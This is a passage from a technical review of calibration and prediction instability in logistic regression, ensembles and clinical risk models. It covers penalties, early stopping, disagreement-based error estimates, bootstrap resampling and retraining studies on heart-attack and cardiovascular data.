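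Choosing the penalty by loss rather than by error hardly affected accuracy, with error rates at τ = 0.5 differing by only about 0.0001, but it did affect the scores. Choosing by loss gave a stronger penalty and, in most settings, much less overconfidence. With few cases per weight, it gave mild underconfidence. Choosing by error gave the smaller gap for some combinations of plentiful data and high noise.

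Choosing λ by loss also made the Bayes-optimal probabilities vary more at a fixed score of 0.75. The formulas suggest that this happens because the penalty changes both the norm and the angle, and a single number λ can't set both to their best values. The λ with the lowest error rate gives the best angle, whatever the norm. The λ with the lowest loss gives a slightly worse angle but a better norm. Choosing by loss therefore narrows the calibration gap but makes the score slightly less informative about individual cases.

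Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe the same conflict more generally. They split the loss into a calibration error and a refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the scores. For penalised logistic regression in high dimensions, they show that the two errors are lowest at different values of λ, so the λ with the lowest validation loss minimises neither. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the two errors were also lowest at different times during training. They recommend tuning for refinement alone and correcting the scores afterwards.

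Clarté and colleagues found that the classifier was still overconfident when they derived the penalty from prior knowledge instead of tuning it. If the true weights come from a known normal distribution and the labels follow a logistic curve, there is a value of λ for which training finds the single most probable weights given the data. With this λ, the classifier's ECE was worse than with either tuned penalty. A score computed from only the most probable weights ignores other weights that fit the data almost as well. The Bayes-optimal probability takes these other weights into account, which on average moves it closer to 0.5.

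### Softening the labels

A penalty can also act on the labels. The Diaconis–Ylvisaker penalty replaces each training label y with αy + (1 − α)q, where q is a prior guess at the probability and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9 and q = 0.5 for every case, positive labels become 0.95 and negative labels 0.05. A score of 1 then has an infinite loss even on a positive case, so the weights can't grow without limit. The fitted weights exist and are unique, even on separable data, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others and the intercept.

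In *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*, Sterzinger (2026) worked out the limit of this method for normal features and fewer weights than training cases. The paper is mainly about estimating and testing individual weights, but one result applies directly to scores. Rescaling the fitted weights and removing any part that comes from the prior guess centres them on the true weights. With this adjustment and the true intercept, the fitted pre-activation of a new case equals the true one plus independent normal noise, which doesn't vanish as n and d grow together.

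A classifier with this kind of noise is overconfident, even though its weights are right on average. If the true pre-activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and the noise has standard deviation 1, only about 79% of cases with an adjusted score of 0.90 are positive. Correcting the bias of the weights is therefore the wrong fix for getting probabilities, though it may be right for finding out which features matter.

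Sterzinger gives the function that turns the fitted pre-activation into a calibrated probability, and shows that no other function of that pre-activation comes closer to the true probabilities. The function depends on the intercept and the signal strength, which are unknown in practice, but Sterzinger proposes a consistent way to estimate them from the labels and features. Cases with the same fitted pre-activation still get the same probability, even when their true probabilities differ.

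Softened labels can also cause underconfidence. If α stays at 0.9 as the dataset grows, a case with a true probability of 0.95 has an average softened label of 0.905, and a model flexible enough to fit the softened labels would output 0.905. Like a weight penalty, the mixing has to fade as n grows for the scores to approach the true probabilities.

### Stopping before convergence

Gradient descent usually starts with all weights at zero, where every score is 0.5. The norm of the weights grows during training, so stopping early is another way to keep it small. Wu and colleagues proved that this can work well even with more weights than training cases.

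They assume normal features and labels that follow the logistic curve. The features may have very different variances, and there may be infinitely many of them, but the variances must add up to a finite total. What they call "calibration error" is

C(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − true probability of x)²]

C is the mean squared pointwise error, so it can be large even for a calibrated classifier. It is at most half the excess loss, which is the expected loss on new cases minus the expected loss of the true weights. For example, an excess loss of 0.01 limits the root-mean-square pointwise error to about 0.07.

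Their main result is that every problem of this kind has a stopping time at which the excess loss goes to zero as n grows, so the early-stopped scores approach the true probabilities case by case. In the proof, u is any fixed set of weights, and gradient descent stops as soon as its training loss is lower than u's. Just before that step, the distance from the current weights to u is at most ‖u‖, so their norm is at most 2‖u‖. Early-stopped weights therefore fit the training data as well as u without being much larger. The result follows from choosing u to be the true weights, or only their most important components when the full norm is infinite.

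Training to convergence has the opposite effect. When a model has more weights than there are cases, the data are separable, and every score tends to 0 or 1. A case with a true probability of 0.8 then contributes at least 0.04 to C, however large n is. Wu and colleagues proved that C stays above a positive constant. They also proved that the expected loss on new cases becomes infinite, because eventually a case with a score of practically 0 turns out to be positive.

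Shrinking the weights after convergence wouldn't fully make up for not stopping early, because the direction of the weights can be worse too. For one class of problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many training cases to get close to the best error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 2,000 weights, both the loss and the error rate on new cases fell at first and then rose as training went on.

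The theorem's stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this large limitation and describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. The result is still useful because it shows that good weights exist somewhere along the path. With a large enough validation set, stopping at the lowest validation loss should find weights about as good, although this is an inference from the theorem that they did not prove.

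This result is also compatible with that of Clarté and colleagues, who find that a large pointwise error remains however much n grows, because the two settings have different features. In theirs, the number of equally important features grows in proportion to n. In the setting of Wu and colleagues, most of the variance belongs to a limited number of features, and the rest matter less and less. If the variance of the i-th feature falls like 1/i² and ‖w\*‖ is finite, Wu and colleagues' bound on the excess loss shrinks like n^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. With d equally important features, the bound is of order d/n, which doesn't shrink when the number of cases per weight is constant.

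Early stopping resembles a weight penalty, but the two aren't interchangeable. Wu and colleagues proved that when the penalty strength λ is 1 divided by the product of step size and number of steps, the two methods give weights that differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in norm by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. These limits are loose for scores, since multiplying the weights by 3.415 would turn a score of 0.70 into 0.95.

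### More weights than inputs

In plain logistic regression, adding weights means adding features, so one can't tell whether overconfidence comes from the number of weights or from the difficulty of a high-dimensional problem. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues separate the two in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) by using random features. They pass D inputs through a layer of random, untrained connections to produce d new features, then fit logistic regression to those. The result is a very simple neural network in which only the last layer is trained. They can then vary d, and with it the number of trained weights, while keeping D and the number of cases fixed.

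With two training cases per input and almost no penalty, the error rate rose with d, peaked near the point where the training data become separable, and then fell, a pattern called double descent. The calibration gap followed the same pattern. At the peak, the gap at a score of 0.75 was 0.25, the worst value possible for a score unrelated to the true probability, and it shrank with more weights. Adding weights can therefore improve calibration when the number of cases is fixed.

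That improvement must depend on the small penalty, which was 0.0001 in some of the calculations. Without a penalty, the weights would diverge for every d beyond the peak and the scores would all go to 0 or 1. So the result doesn't show that having many weights is safe on its own.

Tuning the penalty removed the peak in the error rate but did not always remove the peak in the gap. When Clarté and colleagues chose λ by error rate, the classifier was overconfident for every d, and most overconfident near the same point. When they chose λ by loss, the scores were better calibrated but went from overconfident to underconfident as d grew. The peak disappeared in a setting with ten cases per input and less label noise.

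They also averaged the predictions over many plausible weights, choosing λ to make the training labels as probable as possible. This method, called empirical Bayes, needs no validation data. It had almost the same error rate as the classifier tuned by loss, and its gap stayed close to zero for every d. The Laplace method, an approximation that takes less computation, averages over a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights. It always moves scores towards 0.5, which helps an overconfident classifier but worsened the calibration of the one that was already well calibrated. In this model, choosing λ by error rate and then rescaling the weights on held-out data worked best overall.

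### The wrong curve

Penalties and early stopping deal with weights that are too large because data are limited. A wrong model causes errors that remain even with unlimited data. Clarté and colleagues' first model includes such an error, because the labels follow a probit curve and the classifier uses a logistic one.

At τ = 2 and a score of 0.75, the unpenalised classifier's gap levelled off at about 0.0011 as the number of cases per weight grew. To check that the wrong curve was responsible, Clarté and colleagues repeated the calculation with logistic labels, from 10 to 10,000 cases per weight. The gap then shrank in proportion to d/n at all three scores they tried, as Bai and colleagues had proved.

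A gap of 0.0011 is negligible, but it is larger with less noise, because more of the true probabilities lie far from 0.5, where the two curves have different shapes. At τ = 0.5 the fitted norm approaches 3.53 with unlimited data, and the gap formula gives these values:

| Score | Frequency of positives | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.591 | 0.009 |
| 0.75 | 0.733 | 0.017 |
| 0.90 | 0.893 | 0.007 |
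| 0.937 | 0.937 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | −0.005 |

The classifier is slightly overconfident at scores up to 0.937 and slightly underconfident above that. An unpenalised classifier can't be overconfident at every score on its own training set, or on new cases if it was trained on unlimited data, so overconfidence at some scores must be balanced by underconfidence at others. With limited data, the inflated weights hide this pattern. At a score of 0.99, the classifier became underconfident only when there were around 50 cases per weight.

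Mislabelled data make the logistic model wrong in a more harmful way. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies two normally distributed clusters of cases, one for each label, with a fraction of the labels flipped at random. If 10% are flipped, the probability of a positive label stays between 0.1 and 0.9, but the logistic curve still runs from 0 to 1. With unlimited data the fitted weights have the right direction, so the classifier picks the more likely label, but any case it scores at 0.99 has a true probability of at most 0.90. By the same balancing argument, the classifier must be underconfident at some less extreme scores. This pattern is the reverse of the one for probit labels, so someone who knows only that the curve is wrong can't tell which way to correct a score.

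Early stopping doesn't fix this. Buna and colleagues proved that, for suitable features, it achieves the best possible rate for the error in predicted labels despite the flips. But their rule stops when the norm of the weights reaches four times ‖w\*‖, where w\* is a particular set of weights with the best direction. The weights with the lowest expected loss have a norm of at most twice ‖w\*‖, and the result doesn't guarantee that the scores at the stopping point are calibrated. Wu and colleagues note a similar limit to their theorem. If the labels don't follow a logistic curve, early stopping still approaches the lowest loss a linear classifier can have, but the guarantee about true probabilities no longer holds.

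## How far the scores of independently trained learners differ in theory

Two learners can be equally well calibrated and still give the same patient very different scores, as in groups A and C of the invented population. The joint density that Loureiro and colleagues derived describes how often one learner outputs, for example, about 0.9 while another outputs about 0.6 for the same case.

Logistic regression with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² gives the same scores on every run that reaches the minimum with the same data and features, even if the starting weights and the order of the training cases are random. The logistic loss is convex, which means that the loss halfway between two sets of weights is never higher than the average of their losses. Adding the penalty makes the loss at the halfway point strictly lower than that average, so two different sets of weights can't both have the lowest loss.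 The scores can therefore differ only if training stops before the minimum or the learners have different features or training cases.

### Same data, different features

Loureiro and colleagues gave all the learners the same n training cases but gave each learner its own random features. As in the double-descent calculations, an untrained layer turns D inputs into d features for logistic regression with a small penalty. The inputs are standard normal. The layer multiplies them by a random matrix, different for each learner, and then applies a fixed S-shaped curve.

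The labels contain no noise. A case is positive when its true pre-activation ν, a weighted sum of the D inputs, is above zero, so its true probability is 0 or 1 and any score in between has a pointwise error. All the uncertainty comes from having too few training cases and from features that capture the inputs imperfectly.

The main theorem covers the limit in which n, d and D grow in fixed proportions. For a new case, ν and the pre-activations μ₁, μ₂, … of the learners are jointly normal with mean 0, and four numbers determine their distribution:

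- ρ is the variance of ν, the size of the true signal.
- m is the covariance of ν with a learner's pre-activation, the overlap with the true signal.
- q₀ is the variance of one learner's pre-activation.
- q₁ is the covariance between the pre-activations of two learners.

The last three solve a system of equations that depends on the proportions, the penalty and the curve. Of these, q₀ and m are familiar from the theory of a single learner, where q₀ corresponds to the squared norm ‖ŵ‖² and m/√(ρq₀) to cos θ. The third, q₁, is new in this theorem.

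Because all the variables are normally distributed, each learner's pre-activation splits into three independent parts. The table gives their variances, along with values for an invented example with ρ = 1, m = 1.2, q₀ = 4 and q₁ = 3.

| Part of the pre-activation | Variance | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True signal | m²/ρ | 1.44 |
| Error common to all learners | q₁ − m²/ρ | 1.56 |
| Error of this learner alone | q₀ − q₁ | 1.00 |

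Only the last part differs between learners. The common error is larger in this example, and comparing learners can't reveal it.

### The density of two scores

A score s corresponds to the pre-activation z = σ⁻¹(s). Near s, a small change in the score corresponds to a change in z that is 1/(s(1 − s)) times as large, because s(1 − s) is the slope of the logistic function there. Changing variables from pre-activations to scores therefore gives the joint density

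p(s₁, s₂) = N(z₁, z₂) / [s₁(1 − s₁) · s₂(1 − s₂)]

where N is the normal density of two pre-activations with variance q₀ and covariance q₁:

N(z₁, z₂) = exp(−(q₀z₁² − 2q₁z₁z₂ + q₀z₂²) / (2(q₀² − q₁²))) / (2π√(q₀² − q₁²))

If q₁ is close to q₀, the density concentrates along the diagonal s₁ = s₂. If q₁ is close to zero, one learner's score carries almost no information about the other's.

The disagreement rate follows from a geometric argument. Divide both pre-activations by their standard deviation √q₀, so that they become standard normal numbers with correlation q₁/q₀. Such a pair behaves like the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow in the plane casts on two lines, where the angle between the lines is arccos(q₁/q₀). The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow points into one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. Dividing the two wedges by the full circle, 2π, gives

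disagreement rate = arccos(q₁/q₀) / π

The same argument with ν in place of the second learner gives the error rate of a single learner:

error rate = arccos(m/√(ρq₀)) / π

In the example, the two learners disagree on 23% of cases and each mislabels 30%.

A score of 0.90 corresponds to a pre-activation of about 2.20. Among the cases that one learner scores at 0.90, the true pre-activations have a mean of (m/q₀) · 2.20 = 0.66 and a standard deviation of √(ρ − m²/q₀) = 0.80, so about 80% of them are positive. The second learner's pre-activations for the same cases have a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 1.32. The second learner's score therefore lies between about 0.28 and 0.99 in 95% of these cases, and it gives the opposite label in about 11%.

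Recalibration could remove the first learner's calibration gap of 0.10 here, but it would not fix the other problem, because no function of the first learner's score can recover what the second learner would have output.

The spread also depends on a case's average pre-activation across learners. In this model, the learner's own error has the same variance for every case, but it changes the score most near a pre-activation of 0, where the logistic function is steepest. If the average is 0, 95% of learners score the case between 0.12 and 0.88. If the average is 2.20, the range is 0.56 to 0.98.

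### More weights bring more agreement

Loureiro and colleagues solved the equations for two training cases per input and a penalty of 0.0001, and checked the results against 1,000 simulations. The disagreement rate fell as the number of weights per training case rose.

The plotted example of the joint density has about 0.13 weights per training case. At that ratio, each learner has about one feature for every four inputs. Large disagreements between two learners' scores are therefore unsurprising, because each learner can use only about a quarter of the directions in which cases vary, and the other uses a different quarter.

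The random matrices matter less as the number of features grows far beyond the number of inputs and the number of training cases. The functions a learner can fit depend on sums over its features, and these sums approach the same values for every matrix. In this limit, called the kernel limit, q₁ equals q₀ and the spread disappears. The paper shows this explicitly for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. The paper's equations for the logistic loss have the same kind of solution.

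### Averaging and voting

Averaging the pre-activations of K learners divides the variance of their individual errors by K without changing the signal or the common error. The average has variance q₁ + (q₀ − q₁)/K, which replaces q₀ in the formula for the error rate. As K grows, this variance approaches q₁. In the example, the error rate falls from 29.5% for one learner to 27.2% for three, and can't fall below 25.6% however many one trains.

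A majority vote is the obvious alternative. Loureiro and colleagues compared the two methods for three learners, and averaging always had the lower error rate. A vote counts a learner with a score of 0.51 as much as one with a score of 0.99, so it discards information about which side of the boundary a case is on. The difference is small in the invented example, where the vote of three mislabels 27.6% of cases. With a very large number of learners the two methods agree, because most learners then vote for the side that the average pre-activation is on. (Averaging also changes calibration, which is a separate matter from the error rate.)

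Averaging helped most when there were few weights per training case, which is when the learners disagreed most. It also removed the peak in the error rate near the point where the training data become separable. That peak comes from errors that differ between learners, so it is a problem for anyone who uses only one.

### Agreement is weak evidence of correctness

Once the learners had enough weights to separate the training data, adding more hardly changed the error rate of the average over infinitely many learners, while the disagreement rate of individual learners kept falling. The extra weights removed the errors specific to each learner but not the error they shared. In the kernel limit, all learners agree on every score but still mislabel many cases, because they learn from the same limited data and pick up the same misleading chance patterns.

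In the invented example, two learners disagree on 23% of cases. The label is yes or no, so exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Each learner is wrong in half of these cases, which accounts for 11.5 percentage points of its 29.5% error rate. The other 18 points are cases where both are wrong. So among the 77% of cases on which they agree, about 23% have the wrong label. Agreement from a second learner therefore lowers the risk of error from 30% to 23%, which is useful but far from a confirmation. Even when both learners output 0.90, only 84% of the cases are positive.

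*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives a similar result for panels of judges that grade responses. Suppose ten judges each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average squared distance of their grades from the panel's mean is 0.9, and the mean has an error variance of 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average squared distance falls to 0.09 and the error variance of the mean rises to 0.91, so the judges agree more closely although their mean is less accurate. Comparing the judges with one another cannot reveal this shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions.

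Many researchers nevertheless use the variance between networks as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) examines this practice for regression on random features, with more features than training cases. If the random features were exactly normal, the variance between learners would be proportional to the predictive variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty, but this doesn't hold for more realistic features. A small spread between large models may therefore reflect the number of features more than the amount of evidence about a case.

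### When disagreement equals error

A well-known experiment seems to contradict this. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of neural networks and compared their disagreement rate with their error rate on new images. If two networks each have an error rate of 0.34, their disagreement rate could be anything from 0 to 0.68. It turned out to be close to 0.34. These are their averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10:

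| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training images | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Initial weights | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the training images | 0.335 | 0.302 |

Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so if the disagreement rate always equaled the error rate, anyone could estimate a classifier's error rate by training it twice and comparing the predictions.

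Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two learners disagree equals the error rate of one learner, on average over training runs, if the learners' votes are calibrated. This kind of calibration concerns the fraction of learners that choose a label, not the logistic score of any one learner. The proof for two classes starts with the cases that a fraction q of learners label positive. Two random learners disagree on such a case with probability 2q(1 − q), since either one may be the learner that votes positive. If the votes are calibrated, a fraction q of these cases are positive, and a random learner gets them wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are negative, and a random learner gets them wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. This holds for every q, so the two rates are also equal over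 all cases.

The model of Loureiro and colleagues makes it possible to test the condition. Setting the formulas for the two rates equal gives

q₁/√q₀ = m/√ρ

In the invented example, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1.2, so the equality fails, and disagreement (23%) understates the error (30%). The votes are also badly calibrated. When 90% of learners label a case positive, the chance that it is positive is only 76%. The formulas imply that the votes in this model are calibrated exactly when the two rates are equal.

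Nothing in the training procedure enforces the condition. In the kernel limit the disagreement rate is zero, so it could equal the error rate only if the learners made no errors. Logistic regression with a penalty and fixed features is another extreme case, because training it twice on the same data gives a disagreement rate of zero, whatever its error rate.

Learners trained on separate data can fail in the opposite direction, by disagreeing more often than they err. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque et al., 2024) derives q₁ = m²/ρ for two ridge regression learners with normal features and separate datasets. The same holds for logistic regression, because the errors perpendicular to the true weights point in unrelated random directions and the learners share only the true signal. With noiseless labels, the disagreement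 rate is arccos(cos² θ)/π and the error rate is θ/π, so disagreement is higher by a factor of up to √2.

The experiments with images show the same pattern, but much more weakly. Disagreement was slightly higher than error for networks trained on different images and lower than error for networks trained on the same images. It is unclear why disagreement and error are so much closer in real networks than in these simple models, though one difference is that real networks train their features.

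Label noise also makes the disagreement rate differ from the error rate. In the earlier probit model with τ = 0.5 and ten cases per weight, logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of cases, but two such learners with separate training data would disagree on only about 13.5%. With unlimited data they would never disagree, but their error rate would still be 14.8%, the same as for the true weights.

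*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the equality by splitting the error into bias and variance. If we write each label as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, the disagreement rate is the variance of this list across learners, and the error rate is half its expected squared distance from the correct list. That squared distance is the variance plus the squared bias, where the bias is the difference between the learners' average list and the correct one. The two rates are therefore equal when the squared bias equals the variance. Disagreement gives the error rate only if we already know how the squared bias compares with the variance.

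### A circular argument?

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theorem is nearly a restatement of its assumption. The disagreement rate, 2q(1 − q), is the error rate one would expect if the vote fractions were the true probabilities, so it matches the actual error rate of a calibrated ensemble almost by definition. The same statement holds without separate training runs, for a single classifier whose labels are drawn at random according to its scores.

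Their practical objection is more serious. Checking whether the votes are calibrated on new data requires labels, and with labels one could simply count the errors. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also use the calibration error of the votes to bound the difference between the two rates, but the bound is loose and hard to check. For networks with different initial weights, the bound was about 0.10 and the actual difference was 0.03.

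One could avoid this circularity by assuming that calibration carries over from old data to new. To test that assumption, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the calibration of their votes on test images from CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. CINIC-10 adds images of the same categories from another source. On both test sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The assumption is therefore least safe when the new data differ from the old or the networks disagree more, which is when an estimate of the error rate would be most useful.

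Yet the actual difference between the rates levelled off as disagreement grew, and the error rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate. So the empirical pattern is real, and calibration doesn't fully explain it. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, supports this conclusion. On two image collections that differ from the training data, the votes were far from calibrated, but ranking models by agreement closely matched ranking them by performance, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. The collection with the worse calibration had the higher correlation.

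Disagreement is thus a reasonable way to guess which of several neural networks will do better on new images, but a poor way to estimate how often a particular network is wrong. There is even less theoretical reason to trust it for logistic regression.

### Spread from resampled data

Most users of logistic regression have fixed features, so their learners differ mainly because they were trained on different cases. A hospital that recruited a new set of n patients would get different weights. The variance of a case's pre-activation between such learners is q₀ − q₁ on average, where q₁ is now the covariance between learners trained on separate datasets. Retraining experiments on patient data measure this spread by resampling one dataset, because nobody has many new datasets.

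Clarté and colleagues calculated whether resampling gives the right answer in the proportional limit. They studied four methods:

- The pairs bootstrap draws n cases from the dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.
- The residual bootstrap keeps the features of every case and draws new labels from the fitted model.
- Subsampling draws a smaller set of cases without replacement, and the variance is rescaled afterwards to allow for the overlap between sets.
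- The jackknife leaves out one case at a time.

Both kinds of bootstrap work under standard conditions when d is fixed and n grows, and they can also work when d grows slowly. For linear regression, *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2026) cites proofs that the pairs bootstrap works when d^(1+δ)/n goes to zero for some positive δ, and that the residual bootstrap works when d²/n goes to zero. Neither ratio goes to zero in the proportional limit, so these proofs don't apply there.

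The errors are easiest to see in linear regression without a penalty, where the formulas of Clarté and colleagues are simple enough to evaluate by hand. The table gives each bootstrap's estimate of the variance of the weights, divided by the true variance between learners trained on new data.

| Cases per weight | Pairs bootstrap | Residual bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
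| 2 | 2.9 | 0.50 |

The pairs bootstrap exaggerates the spread because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original cases. If the original dataset has two cases per weight, a resampled one has about 1.3 different cases per weight, and a learner trained on so few is much less stable than the original. The residual bootstrap understates the spread because the model fits part of the noise. The residuals are therefore smaller than the noise, and the new labels vary too little.

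For penalised logistic regression, the results were qualitatively similar. All the methods' estimates approached the true variance as the number of cases per weight grew, and the jackknife estimate never fell below it. With a weak penalty, the true and estimated variances both peaked near one case per weight. A stronger penalty made the estimates more accurate when cases were scarce, but with fewer cases than weights they remained wrong even for the best penalty. Under those conditions, both bootstraps underestimated the variance in ridge regression.

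Bootstrapping causes an additional problem for logistic regression without a penalty, because the resampled data can be separable even when the original data are not. Duplicates don't affect whether data are separable, so only the distinct cases in a bootstrap dataset matter, and these are about 63% of the original cases. In the probit model with τ = 2, data are separable below about 2.4 cases per weight. A dataset with three cases per weight is above that threshold, but nearly all of its bootstrap datasets are below it, with about 1.9 distinct cases per weight. The original classifier would have finite weights, but the resampled ones would have scores close to 0 or 1, and the spread between their scores would be mostly an artefact of resampling.

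The number of resampled datasets matters less. The usual variance formula divides by this number, which makes the estimate 10% too low on average with 10 datasets and 1% too low with 100.

Resampling is a poor way to detect errors that all learners share. For example, a penalty pulls every learner's weights towards zero. The bootstrap estimates this bias by comparing the average resampled learner with the original one, but the penalty has shrunk both, so the difference is far too small. For ridge regression with ten cases per weight, the formulas of Clarté and colleagues imply that the pairs bootstrap estimate of the squared bias is only about a hundredth of the true value. The jackknife estimates the bias much more accurately.

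The small difference that does appear is an extra bias from resampling. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) explains it with a single weight. Ridge regression multiplies that weight, on average, by s/(s + λ), where s is the mean square of the feature in the training data. With s = 1 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.5. Resampling makes s vary. If s were 0.5 in half the resampled datasets and 1.5 in the other half, the factors would be 0.33 and 0.60, averaging 0.47. The resampled learners therefore have smaller weights on average than the original, and in logistic regression the same effect would pull their scores towards 0.5.

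For subsampling, one can at least measure the common part directly. *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (2024) derives the limiting correlation between two logistic regressions trained on different random subsets of one dataset and shows how to estimate it from the data. One can then use the estimate to choose the subset size that minimizes the error in the averaged weights of many such learners.

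## Retraining experiments that measure the spread

The formulas for the spread across learners assume normal features and labels that follow a known curve, and medical records rarely satisfy either assumption. Measuring how far a real patient's score would move therefore requires retraining the classifier, usually with the pairs bootstrap.

### Refitting on resampled patients

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend the bootstrap as a routine check for every new medical risk score. For a classifier trained on n people, the procedure is:

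1. Score all n people with the original classifier.
2. Draw n people from the training set with replacement.
3. Train a new classifier on them, repeating every step of the original procedure.
4. Score the original n people with the new classifier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new classifiers.
6. Collect each person's original score and all their new ones.
7. Plot and summarise the differences.

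The third step is easy to get wrong. If the original procedure selected eight features out of thirty, each refit has to repeat the selection from all thirty. Reusing the original eight would leave out the variation that comes from the selection.

The main plot, which Riley and Collins call a prediction instability plot, has the original score on the horizontal axis and the new scores on the vertical axis, often with a band from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. They also compute each person's mean absolute difference. For original score p and scores p₁ to p_B from B refits, it is

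(|p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B

If the original score is 0.20 and four refits give 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.35, the mean absolute difference from the original score is 0.10. Riley and Collins call this quantity the "mean absolute prediction error", but it measures spread, not pointwise error.

### Heart-attack patients

*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart-attack treatments. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. The researchers predicted these deaths from eight features, such as age and blood pressure, using logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and can set some to zero. They then did the same with a random sample of 500 patients, 35 of whom had died.

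| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the original classifier | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Refitted scores for an original score of 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 | about 0 to 0.8 |
| Mean absolute difference, average over patients | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Mean absolute difference, largest for any patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |

The small sample produced the classifier with the higher AUC (which medical papers often call the c-statistic). The AUC was also quite stable, falling between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the refits to the small sample. AUC averages over all pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, so large changes in some patients' scores hardly affect it.

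The range from 0 to 0.8 probably includes the most extreme refits. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 refits for a sample of the same size and reported percentiles instead. One patient with a score of 0.24 had a 95% range from about 0.08 to 0.58, which is narrower but would still be hard for a doctor to use.

The bootstrap itself may cause some of this spread, since a resampled dataset contains, on average, only about 22 of the 35 patients who died. But Riley and colleagues warn that bootstrapping a small, unrepresentative sample can also understate the spread. If none of the 500 patients has a certain combination of symptoms, no patient in a resampled dataset will have it either.

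Riley and Collins tried other sample sizes and methods on the same trial:

| Patients (deaths) | Features | Penalty | Average mean absolute difference | Example of refitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 (2,851) | 7 | None | 0.0027 | |
| 752 (53) | 7 | Lasso | 0.019 | 0.2 to 0.6 for an original 0.4 |
| 752 (53) | 7, plus 20 of pure noise | Lasso | 0.029 | 0.1 to 0.6 for an original 0.3 |
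| 752 (53) | 7, plus 20 of pure noise | None | 0.038 | 0.05 to 0.7 for an original 0.3 |
| 300 (21) | 7 | None | 0.03 | 0.1 to 0.8 for an original 0.5 |

The lasso helped, but much less than adding patients did. It shrinks the weights, which stabilizes the scores, but it also keeps different features in different refits. The 752 patients in the second row are the minimum for seven features under a formula by Riley and others. The formula is designed to limit overfitting and make the average risk accurate, and a sample can meet both goals and still produce unstable individual scores.

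Holding out patients to correct the scores can also increase the spread. When Riley and Collins trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on all 752 patients, the mean absolute difference was 0.019. When they trained on 452 patients and used the other 300 for recalibration, the difference rose to 0.045. They attribute most of the increase to the smaller training set, but 300 patients were also too few to estimate the correction precisely.

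### New samples instead of resampled ones

In a simulation, researchers know the true probabilities and can draw as many training sets as they want. Riley and Collins simulated data with one useful feature and ten useless ones, then trained 1,000 lasso classifiers on separate samples of 100 cases. For one person with a true probability of about 0.5, the classifiers' scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. Even with 5,000 training cases, scores for such a person could differ from the true probability by about 0.1.

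Few medical datasets are large enough for a similar experiment on real people. Pate, Emsley and colleagues used British health records of nearly two million women and about as many men in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores* (2020). They treated these records as the whole population, drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, and trained a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk on each sample. The models were Cox regressions, which predict the time until an event and, like logistic regression, use a weighted sum of features.

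For women with a risk of 9–10% according to a model trained on the whole population, this was the typical distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of their scores:

| Women in each sample | Distance in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1,434 | 14.4 |
| 2,954 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 |
| 50,000 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 |

The distances shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as standard theory predicts for a model with only 13 weights. Making a score ten times as stable therefore takes about a hundred times as many patients. Pate and colleagues chose the sample of 10,000 to resemble the data behind several published risk scores, including one that American guidelines recommend.

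Choosing models with a high AUC reduced the spread only a little. Among the models trained on 10,000 women, the spread within the top third by AUC was still about four fifths of the spread across all of them.

### Separating the data from the algorithm

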